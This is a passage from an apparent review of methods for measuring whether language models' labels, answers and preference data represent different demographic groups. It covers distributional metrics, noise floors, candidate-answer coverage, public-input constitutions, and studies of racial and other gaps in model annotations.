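The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The four indices led to similar conclusions, so the researchers mainly report CV.

A model can score equally for every group and still represent them all poorly. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three groups, and another scores 0.5 for all three. The first has a gap of 0.2 and a CV of 0.10, while the second has the best possible value, 0, on both measures. Yet every group is better off with the first model. Comparing the scores of the worst-off group, 0.7 and 0.5, shows this difference.

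To address this problem, Jian and colleagues also report a combined score, the square root of the product of average JSD and CV, where lower is better. This only partly works. Because the two parts are multiplied, a model that is equally accurate for every group gets a perfect 0 however inaccurate it is. In their results, ChatGLM3-6B has a better combined score than GLM-4-9B, and the best overall, even though its average accuracy is lower (about 0.68 compared with 0.74). It is safer to report the average, the worst group and the spread separately.

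### How much distance chance produces

The example shows what a mean can hide, but with only eight raters it is weak evidence that men and women in general see the comment differently. The men and women are 1.0 apart, and many other ways of grouping the same people give a distance at least that large. Of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four, 46 give a distance of 1.0 or more, and the average over all 70 is 0.97.

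A perfect model would also differ from a small sample of people. Suppose the eight raters' combined answers were the true distribution in a large population, and a model reproduced it exactly. The average distance between the model and a random sample of four members would still be 0.64, which gives an *s* of 0.84. For samples of 100, the average distance would be about 0.13.

Researchers need a noise floor, the distance that sampling alone would produce. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) calculates one for every group and question, and checks it by splitting groups of at least 40 respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between them. This distance is roughly twice what sampling would produce for a perfect model, because each half has fewer people than the full group and both sides of the comparison are samples. A model can therefore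 match the distance between halves and still have errors of its own.

Knowing the floor, which is how much people's labels differ from each other, can change how a result is interpreted. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.49 between the labels of a combination of models and those of people. That is close to the 0.45 between people and other people, and well below the 0.75 between people and a randomised baseline. Sampling noise in human answers similarly limits how high a correlation can be. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), about a fifth of the variance between societies' average answers was sampling noise, so the highest correlation that could be expected for a model was about 0.90.

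Noise also distorts comparisons between groups, because groups with fewer raters have noisier reference distributions. The group that appears worst represented may simply be the one with the fewest raters. Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this by keeping one randomly chosen label per group for each item and repeating the analysis 20 times. For base models, the gaps between groups shrank substantially and a few reversed. For instruction-trained models, the racial gaps shrank but kept their direction in every one.

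Equalising groups in this way is sound when comparing the same model across groups, but a single label per item is a poor basis for ranking models. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) explains why. If 90% of a group would call an item offensive, a model that reports 90% is on average 0.18 away from one randomly chosen label. A model that wrongly reports 100% is only 0.10 away, so the overconfident model scores better. Squaring the differences fixes this, because the averages become 0.09 for the true figure and 0.10 for the false one. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends measures with this property, called strictly proper scoring rules, for testing the probabilities that models report.

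### Flat predictions

A model that gave each of the five ratings a probability of 20%, regardless of the Reddit comment, would have an *s* of 0.78 against the men and 0.85 against the women. It would match the women better than the men's own ratings do (0.75), and better than Llama 70B does when prompted to answer as a woman (0.67). It would also seem to represent women better than men, but only because the women's ratings were more spread out.

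In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and averaged the answers over different orders of the options. The base models' averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. The models appeared to best represent whichever group had the most evenly spread answers.

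The same explanation applied to some earlier findings on opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Within income, ideology and religion, those groups' answers were the closest to evenly spread across the options. The tested models are now old, but the problem depends on the measure and can affect any model with spread-out predictions.

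The remedy is to score a model by its improvement over a flat guess. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, define such a score for a human distribution *P*, a prediction *Q* and a flat distribution *U*:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TV}(P,Q)}{\text{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a flat one scores 0. For the Reddit comment, Llama 70B scores 57 when answering as a man and −20 when answering as a woman. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, because the formula doesn't work on questions where people's answers are flat. The best of their 45 models scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

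Beating a flat guess is weak evidence for claims about a particular group, because a model could do so easily by predicting the whole population's distribution for every group, without capturing any differences between them. The population's distribution is the better baseline for such claims.

### Right totals, wrong items

Suppose everyone agrees that 600 of 1,000 chatbot replies are safe and 400 are unsafe. A labeller that never reads the replies and answers "safe" at random 60% of the time will produce about 600 "safe" labels. The distance between its totals and the human totals is close to zero, but its label distribution differs from the human one by 0.4 on each safe reply and 0.6 on each unsafe reply, an average of 0.48. Only about 52% of its labels are right, compared with 60% if it had called every reply safe.

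Calculating the distance for each item before averaging avoids this problem, which a shuffled baseline can reveal. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) randomly reassigned people's real survey answers to others in the same dataset. This keeps the overall proportions identical but removes any link between a person and an answer, so a model has to do better than the shuffled answers to show that it has learned something about individuals.

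AI-generated labels can match a population's distribution on every item and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose 60% of people give the secular answer to both of two questions about grief, and 40% give the religious answer to both. A model that draws each label independently gets the 60–40 split right on each question, but 48% of its simulated people give one answer of each kind, which no real person did. A developer who wanted to train a model on the religious labellers' preferences could not identify those labellers in such data.

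Researchers have observed this failure in survey simulations. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), one baseline drew each answer independently from the human proportions. Of the paper's baselines, it matched the distributions best and the correlations between questions worst. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested models on experiments in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes. The models came fairly close to how often people favoured each attribute, but they did not consistently reproduce which combinations people chose, such as how far skill made up for country of origin.

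### Reading a distribution from a model

A group's distribution comes from counting people's answers, but researchers have to get a single model's distribution another way. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to its next token (a word or piece of a word). The prompt ends where that token should be an option letter, and the researcher records each letter's probability and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Researchers can also sample the model many times and count the answers, or ask it to write out the distribution, for example "A: 30%, B: 70%".

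Token probabilities and repeated sampling should give similar results when the model writes its answer first and samples are drawn from its unmodified probabilities. Jian and colleagues compared token probabilities with 100 repeated samples on fixed-option survey questions and found an average similarity of 0.98 on the 1 − JSD scale, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

A model's first-token probabilities can differ from how often it gives each answer. The model may open with "My answer is" or with a refusal, in which case the first token reveals little about its choice. If it reasons before answering, the reasoning has often determined the answer before the model writes the letter, so the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as happened in constitutional training. Sampling settings also matter. At a temperature of zero, the model always selects the most probable token, so if it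 gives "secular" a probability of 60%, it will choose "secular" every time.

The order and lettering of options can also affect the result. Ahnert and colleagues collected 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models using eight methods, and repeated the questions with the options reversed or relabelled. Among larger models, agreement between the versions (where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 when the researchers read first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they made the model pick one valid option.

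Language models often match human answer distributions most closely when they write out the distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on how various groups answer opinion questions. Its average total variation from the human answers was 0.23 when it wrote out the distribution, 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and 0.55 when the distribution was taken from its token probabilities. A uniform distribution scored 0.36, so GPT-4 did better than a uniform guess with the first two methods and worse with the third. Part of the error in the sequences was due to chance, since 30 draws from the true distribution would also have differed from it by 0.12.

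Ignorance about people is not the only cause of the gap. Meister and colleagues also told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities still differed greatly from the stated bias, while the distributions and sequences that the models wrote out were much closer. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe a distribution more accurately than they reproduce it under repeated sampling. Models specially trained on human behaviour tended to show the opposite pattern.

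The distribution a model writes out for a group may differ from the labels it produces for a dataset. Researchers should test sampled labels if the developer collects one per item, or token probabilities if the reward model trains on those. Taking more samples from a model gives a more precise estimate of its distribution, but 100 samples from one model are not equivalent to labels from 100 independent judges. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found that repeated runs of a model gave nearly identical distributions that still differed from those of people.

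### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model agree with members of one group more often than with others? | Logistic regression on individual agreement | Opposite differences on different items cancel out |
| Is the model harsher or more lenient than the group? | Difference between means | Groups with very different ratings can share a mean |
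| How closely do its ratings match the group's on an ordered scale? | Earth mover's distance, or *s* | *s* looks high even for poor matches |
| How closely do its labels match when they have no order? | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence makes moderate gaps look tiny |
| Does it choose the group's most common label? | Most-common-label accuracy | Ignores everyone outside the largest camp |
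| Does it know more than a flat guess? | Improvement over a flat distribution | Says nothing about differences between groups |
| Could sampling explain the remaining distance? | Noise floor from random splits or a formula | Needs several raters per group and item |
| Does it serve all groups equally well? | Worst group, largest gap and coefficient of variation, next to the average | Small groups can look worst because of noise |
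| Do its answers to different items fit together as a person's would? | Correlations between items, compared with those in human answers | Needs the same people to label many items |

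## Prompts, candidate answers and principles written before anyone labels

A viewpoint can be missing from the prompts, candidate answers or principles before anyone adds a label. The evidence is strongest for candidate answers, because researchers have asked large national samples of people which answers they prefer and compared those preferences with what models write.

### What people choose and what models write

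Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 15,000 people and 21 language models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They described the values in an answer using two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and similar subjects. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions using factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying scales to explain why certain survey answers tend to go together.

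The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and favour reason and individual choice. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise the environment, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

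The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, such as travel tips, a wedding toast or "Help me talk to my mom." Each prompt came with four short answers written by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers picked the other three by hand from answers the model had written to specification: one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. About 70% of the sets varied along an Inglehart–Welzel dimension, and the rest along individualism or gender roles. Each participant chose a favourite answer from each of 20 sets.

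Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average over their choices. In all five countries, scores centred on "balanced" and spread widely in every direction. The countries hardly differed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the everyday, unpolitical prompts.

The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned one way or the other compared with the balanced answer. Its judgements were correct for 80 to 91% of the hand-picked answers, depending on language and dimension. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way, but less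 strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

When Llama's default answer was among the four, Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, so the 41% does not mean that the other 59% of people disliked what models write. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually duplicated the secular-rational or self-expression option, which gave that side two of the four answers. Including them shifts the human scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. People may also have liked the default for its style.

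Leaving out the defaults also makes individual scores less reliable. If the sets were split equally between the two dimensions, an American's score on each would rest on about three choices, so some of the spread between individuals must be noise. The pooled result is more reliable. An average near "balanced" means that, when people did not choose the default, they picked traditional answers about as often as secular-rational ones.

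### Coverage of the candidate set

Human preferences affect alignment data only if the candidate answers let people express them. Coverage is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one answer with a given viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each model, the most a labeller usually sees. On average, 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

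If each answer has the same independent chance *q* of expressing a viewpoint, the coverage of a set of *n* answers is

$$C = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Coverage of 15% with four answers corresponds to a *q* of about 4%. A developer would then need 23 answers per prompt to reach 60% coverage, far more than a labeller could be asked to read. Even 23 is an underestimate, because *q* varies between prompts, and extra answers add almost no coverage where it is close to zero.

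Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied text. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z_i*, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly the scores influence the choice:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at each step. The values in an answer depend on many tokens together, so the wording can change while the values stay the same. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, and every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and coverage of the four values across settings from 0 to 1.

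### Why labels cannot restore a missing answer

The grieving woman's question shows what the labels lose. Suppose that the reward for an answer *y* has one part that depends on whether it is religious and another that depends on everything else, such as clarity and length:

$$r(y)=w\,v(y)+u(y)$$

Here *v* is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and *w* is how much the labeller values religious comfort. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

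$$r(A)-r(B)=w\,[v(A)-v(B)]+u(A)-u(B)$$

If both candidates are secular, *v*(A) − *v*(B) is zero and *w* drops out. A devout labeller and an atheist who agree about clarity and length would then give the same label. Adding more labellers would not help, and neither would using a model that predicted the devout labeller's views perfectly, because a choice between these two answers cannot record those views. DPO has the same limitation because it fits the same difference.

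Labels on other prompts can still reveal *w* if their candidates include both kinds of answer, but with a coverage of 15%, at most 150 sets in 1,000 do. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem either, because although the model can produce new answers during training, a reward model that never learned *w* has no basis for scoring a religious one higher.

Labellers could write the missing answers themselves. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country, who could describe an alternative when none of the offered answers suited them. Participants also wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. This is slow, and free-text answers need further work before they can serve as candidates, but it's one of the few ways to find viewpoints that the model didn't generate and the researchers didn't think of.

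### Sampling answers that differ from one another

A method that needs fewer resources is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with a two-sentence prompt that asks one model to write four responses representing diverse values in a single output, and to mark where each begins. Unlike in independent sampling, the model has its earlier answers in context as it writes the next, so it can avoid repeating them.

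The prompt doesn't mention any particular values, yet average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional answers and from 30% to 53% for survival answers. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default. When GPT-4o was asked about procrastination in this way, one answer defended taking a break and another suggested doing five minutes of work.

To test whether better coverage improves training, the researchers took 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM, most of them for training, and built three sets of candidates. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the first set by independent sampling and the third by negatively correlated sampling. The second set was PRISM's original answers, from 21 models. A GPT-4o judge then labelled each set by choosing the candidate closest to one of the four values. The team trained two Llama models on these labels, and the same judge compared the trained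 models' answers with the original models'. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Value rewarded by the judge | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
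| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The judge applied one fixed preference to every set, so weak or confused labellers cannot explain the failures in the first two columns. Using 21 models instead of one helped only a little, because their answers lean the same way. Even secular-rational values, which the models' answers already tend to express, were hard to teach from candidates that were all secular-rational to a similar degree.

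Zhang and colleagues tested 32 combinations of four training methods, two models and the four values. Negatively correlated candidates from one model beat the candidates from 21 models in 31 of them. The exception was steering the 8B model towards survival values with examples in its prompt, which failed with both sets of candidates. Some of the other gains were small. For example, supervised fine-tuning alone brought the win rate for secular-rational values to only 55 to 57%.

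The researchers are less sure that their remedy works than that independent sampling fails. They tested it on two broad dimensions, and many disagreements fall outside them. The prompt also lets the model decide which values count as diverse. Four in ten sets still had no traditional answer, and a set that does include one may offer a Christian answer to a Muslim, or an outsider's idea of what a believer would like to hear. Coverage measures whether a set contains some answer of a given kind, but only members of the group can say whether they would want that answer.

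### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of a conversation, labellers chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. The researchers instructed labellers to give their personal opinions, not to judge what a company might value. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice.

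At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so it records disagreement over individual prompts. PRISM cannot show this because it has only one person per prompt. Ten people are still too few to measure a group's views on one prompt, especially as they may come from several groups.

The labellers are less representative than the survey participants. The recruiters had targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity but missed several. In India, 69% of the labellers were men, and only 8% of the American labellers had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 struggled with the labelling software and often needed help by video call. Everyone needed some English, even to label in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English. A second round of recruitment and a selection algorithm produced a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and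 ethnicity, but not on education. The researchers warn against treating this subset as fully representative.

The prompts also limit what the dataset can show. Labellers wrote some of them, on subjects that mattered to them. Llama 3.3 70B generated the 1,146 English prompts that the team set in advance, and professional translators put these into the other languages. Llama's instructions excluded mental and emotional health, physical health, politics, and human and civil rights. This avoids distressing or risky material but also removes many of the questions on which people's values differ most. The grieving woman's message would probably have been excluded. A labeller who had lost a parent could still have raised the subject, but the dataset would then usually contain only that person's judgment of the answers.

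### Whose questions synthetic prompts contain

Few published studies directly compare the people, problems and customs in model-written prompts with those of a target population. Most available studies instead test whether the text is fluent or plausible, or whether it improves a model trained on it.

The closest thing to a direct audit is *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), a test set about people with few options, such as refugees without papers or workers who cannot leave an employer. The researchers wanted 400 first-person requests for help that never state the constraint on the writer, since people rarely explain what is normal to them. They first tried to generate the messages with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, using worked examples, multi-step pipelines and adversarial prompting. The models named the constraint, hid it so well that a reader from the region could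 not work it out, or described the situation as a Western observer would.

One pair of prompts is about a woman from Somalia living with the effects of genital cutting. In the human-written version, she says that urinating is slow and painful, that her roommates think something is wrong, and that back home this was normal for all the girls. In the model-written version, she remembers being held down as a child and asks whether that is connected to how her body is now. Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that a woman raised where the practice is normal would not make this clinical connection.

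The paper gives examples of the failures but does not count them, and the researchers judged the model-written prompts by their own criteria. Some survivors surely do connect the two. The human-written prompts have stronger support. In a blind test, 57 people from 37 countries read a random sample of 200 prompts, each seeing only those set in their own region, and correctly identified the writer's situation in 94.5% of them. The team recruited these readers mainly through international student groups, so the readers knew the countries but had probably not lived under the constraints in question.

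*HearsayBench* also had fifteen models answer its prompts, and a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for recognising the person's situation than for giving advice the person could act on, by an average of 0.81 points. For example, a stateless person who goes to the police may risk detention. If all the candidate answers recommend going to the police, a labeller who knows about this risk has no way to record it.

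Many datasets for languages other than English begin as translations, so their questions can still reflect the people who wrote the originals. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes "Indian" medical dialogues that developers made by translating Western consultations or adding Indian names and expressions. These dialogues can look Indian while the doctor and patient still interact as they would in the original setting. The paper proposes comparing how often particular features of interaction occur in synthetic and reference conversations, which would show where a dataset differs from its target instead of giving it one overall score for realism.

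Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, likewise found limited demographic and cultural grounding in translated instruction data. For their own dataset of 9.5 million items in 13 Indian languages and English, they translated only the reasoning tasks, such as mathematics. For the open-ended tasks, a model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia pages in each language, including pages on festivals, food, crafts and religious practices. Native speakers of five of the languages then checked 2,000 items and gave the lowest mark in only 27 of about 10,000 ratings. GPT-4o agreed with them well on toxicity, which was rare, but less well on whether the language sounded natural. However, Wikipedia is a poor guide to what a widow or a farm worker would ask a chatbot, and high marks for quality do not show whose concerns the questions reflect.

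The plausibility checks that exist are small. For *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), people from several cultures judged characters' intentions in synthetic conversations and found 78.7% of the culture-specific intentions plausible. They also reviewed five whole conversations per culture, and one evaluator noted that the assessment reflected only their own region. The researchers call for large studies across many demographic groups. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), on synthetic data for African languages, relies on automatic checks of provenance, leakage and consistency. It does not claim that the data is culturally plausible, and it recommends that speakers of each language review the data before anyone uses it.

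Some developers specify demographics when they generate prompts. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extracts countries, ethnicities and affected groups from published sources and builds test questions around them to find questions that make models fail. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), the instructions for generating political prompts tell Claude Opus 4.8 not to default to American or Western ones. Such an instruction shows that the researchers expected a Western slant, but its effect is unknown until someone counts how many of the generated prompts are still American or Western. A list of countries attached to the prompts is not enough to establish that they are representative, because a model can mention Somalia and still write as an outsider.

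### Principles gathered from the public

A developer can also try to represent the public in the principles that guide the labels. Each principle covers many prompts, so people can contribute without labelling thousands of answers. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers sought a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on existing rules or added their own on the online deliberation platform Polis. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team then selected rules by vote, grouped them, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result.

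Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and performed equally well on other tasks. Low bias on a benchmark does not show that the model agrees with the 1,000 participants about particular answers. Choosing principles by vote also favours widely shared ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a form of majority rule, since the chosen principles govern the model even when it serves people who voted against them.

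OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead inferred rules from people's reactions to examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 synthetic prompts on value-laden subjects and explained their choices. Three of the answers were meant to cover different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The participants did not review the Spec itself.

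An average of 80% can hide a group that disagrees far more often. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Researchers and a model turned the rankings and explanations into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The reviewers had reasons that participants could not have weighed, such as the risk that a rule harmless in one conversation might permit large-scale political manipulation. The final Spec therefore reflects both public input and company policy.

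Broad support for a principle does not determine how a model will apply it. Suppose that 90% of a representative sample endorse the rule "Comfort mourners in a way that respects their beliefs." Religious voters may expect the model to offer prayer unless the mourner objects, and secular voters may expect it to avoid religion unless the mourner brings it up. The grieving woman did not mention her beliefs, so either answer fits the rule and the labelling model chooses between them. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with its ranking model, since how the Spec is interpreted depends on which model does the ranking and probably on the human preference data used earlier to train that model.

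Models also break rules whose meaning is clear. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of that rise was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers using short rubrics that researchers had checked, so the scores measure compliance with OpenAI's reading of each rule, which might differ from that of the people who inspired it. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and it notes that a definitive test would require asking them about each change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

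## Whose judgments a model's labels match by default

Developers who replace human labellers with a model usually don't specify whose judgment the model should give. These default labels still match some groups better than others. In nearly all the available data, they match White labellers modestly better than Black labellers, while the best-matched gender, age group and education level vary by dataset. Instruction-trained models also put most of their probability on one answer, so their labels hide much of the disagreement among people.

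Almost all of this evidence comes from ratings of how offensive, polite or hateful a text is. Far fewer studies directly compare how a model and different demographic groups choose between two candidate answers, although most preference data consists of such choices.

### The main comparisons

Occhipinti and colleagues ran the broadest test of open-weight models, covering 23 models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their human data consists of 43,402 judgments by 971 people on 7,210 texts. The labellers rated how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was or how polite a workplace email was. For each text, the researchers used the similarity score *s* to compare the model's probabilities over the five ratings with the ratings from each group.

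All the base models and most of the instruction-trained ones matched White labellers better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap in *s* between White and Black labellers was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-trained models. On a five-point scale, closing those gaps would mean moving about 36% and 19% of the probability by one step, respectively. Averaged over the three tasks, every model matched college graduates better than people with a high-school education or less. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models generally matched the oldest labellers best, while most instruction-trained models matched the youngest best.

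Two earlier studies had found similar results on race. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, measured how far the labels of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were from those of individual people. Both models were further from Black labellers than from White ones, by 0.19 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale of offensiveness and by 0.14 to 0.15 points on politeness. Gender made no clear difference. Each additional year of a labeller's age added about 0.01 points to the distance on offensiveness, so a forty-year age difference would have a larger effect than the racial gap. All the demographic traits together explained little of the variation in distance, and the researchers could not identify one clear default persona. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective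 Judgments*, found that nine models were closer to White labellers than to Black or Asian ones on both tasks, and slightly closer to women than to men on politeness.

Brown and colleagues concluded the opposite, that researchers need not worry much about models under-representing particular groups. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash three differently worded prompts for each of four datasets. The models' labels matched White labellers' more often for offensiveness and politeness, but less often for posts that volunteers in many countries had judged for hate speech. They matched men's labels more often for toxic comments on Wikipedia, but less often in two of the other datasets. Within a dataset, the three models' labels mostly matched the same groups more closely. Brown and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the texts and the labellers rather than to a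 general bias in the models.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smaller open-weight model Solar with about 219,000 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. The only difference that held in all five datasets was that the models' labels correlated less with Black labellers' judgments than with White labellers'. For GPT-4o mini, the gap in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Differences between men and women, or involving Asian and Hispanic labellers, were unreliable or changed direction between datasets.

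### Where the results agree and where they conflict

Grouping the results by dataset instead of by study removes much of the conflict. Occhipinti's and Brown's teams both used POPQUORN, the collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings in which Maurer and colleagues found no general demographic effects.

| What people judged | Race or ethnicity that models match better | Gender | Education |
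|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | White over Black | Little or no difference | People without a degree, for most instruction-trained models |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | White over Black | None, or a slight lean to women | College graduates |
| Intimacy of tweets | White over Black | No difference | Evenly split between models |
| Hate speech in posts (NLPositionality) | Studies disagree | Slight lean to women | People without a degree |
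| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | Not recorded | Men | No clear difference |

On POPQUORN, the two teams agree about race and also find that the best-matched education group depends on the task. College graduates were the best-matched group on politeness for all 12 of the instruction-trained models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 best matched people with a high-school education or less. The closer overall match to college graduates is therefore an average over tasks with different results. The racial gap also varies, falling to 0.023 on offensiveness, where 3 of the 12 models did not match White labellers better than Black ones.

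Many of these studies use POPQUORN, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Its offensiveness ratings come from 262 people, only 65 of whom Brown and colleagues count as non-White. If a few Black labellers in this pool rate texts in an unusual way, the same gap will appear in every study that uses the pool. The other four datasets that Alipour and colleagues analysed therefore provide more valuable confirmation.

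The conflict about race comes from the hate-speech judgments in a dataset that Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, collected from volunteers, with participants from 87 countries in the project as a whole. Three teams have compared models with these judgments and obtained three different results:

- Santy and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels correlated about equally with those of White (0.38), Asian (0.39) and Black (0.37) volunteers.
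- Alipour and colleagues found correlations for GPT-4o mini of 0.66 with White, 0.65 with Asian and 0.41 with Black volunteers.
- Brown and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o mini, found less agreement with White volunteers than with all others.

### Merging groups

Part of the explanation is that Brown's team classed everyone as either White or non-White. According to Alipour and colleagues' figures, Asian volunteers gave more than half of the non-White labels in this dataset, and Black volunteers gave less than a fifth. GPT-4o mini matched Asian volunteers almost as well as White ones. The result for the non-White class therefore mostly reflects the good match with Asian volunteers and hides the poor match with Black volunteers.

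Merging can hide such a gap, but it would not by itself make White volunteers the worse-matched class. Missing answers about ethnicity may have contributed to that result. Brown and colleagues count 296 White volunteers, 766 non-White volunteers and only 19 whose ethnicity is unknown. In Santy and colleagues' published figures, White volunteers gave 1,831 of the roughly 3,100 hate-speech labels with a stated ethnicity, and about 1,900 more labels had no stated ethnicity. Brown and colleagues may have counted people who skipped the question as non-White, although the two teams may also have used different releases of the data.

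Brown's team also asked the models whether a post was toxic, which is a broader category than hate speech, the category the volunteers had judged. A model that answers "yes" more often because of the broader wording will agree more with whichever group calls more posts hateful. Alipour and colleagues gave the models the same wording that the human labellers had seen, so their comparison is fairer. The models' apparently closer agreement with non-White volunteers is weak evidence that models represent Black labellers well.

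### The choice of measure

Brown's and Alipour's results also look further apart than they are, because the teams use different scales. Brown and colleagues' figures of 0.46 to 0.55 come from logistic regressions and are not the shares of labels on which model and person agreed. A figure of 0.50 appears to mean no difference between two groups. If so, 0.55 means that the odds of agreement are 22% higher for one group than for the other.

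In a similar regression, Alipour and colleagues found that the odds of an exact match were 11% lower for Black labellers than for White ones, after allowing for several other factors. On Brown's scale that would be 0.47, well within the range that Brown's team considers unimportant. If a model matched White labellers' ratings 60% of the time, it would match Black labellers' ratings about 57% of the time. The effect can be small, as Brown's team emphasises, and still recur, as Alipour's team emphasises.

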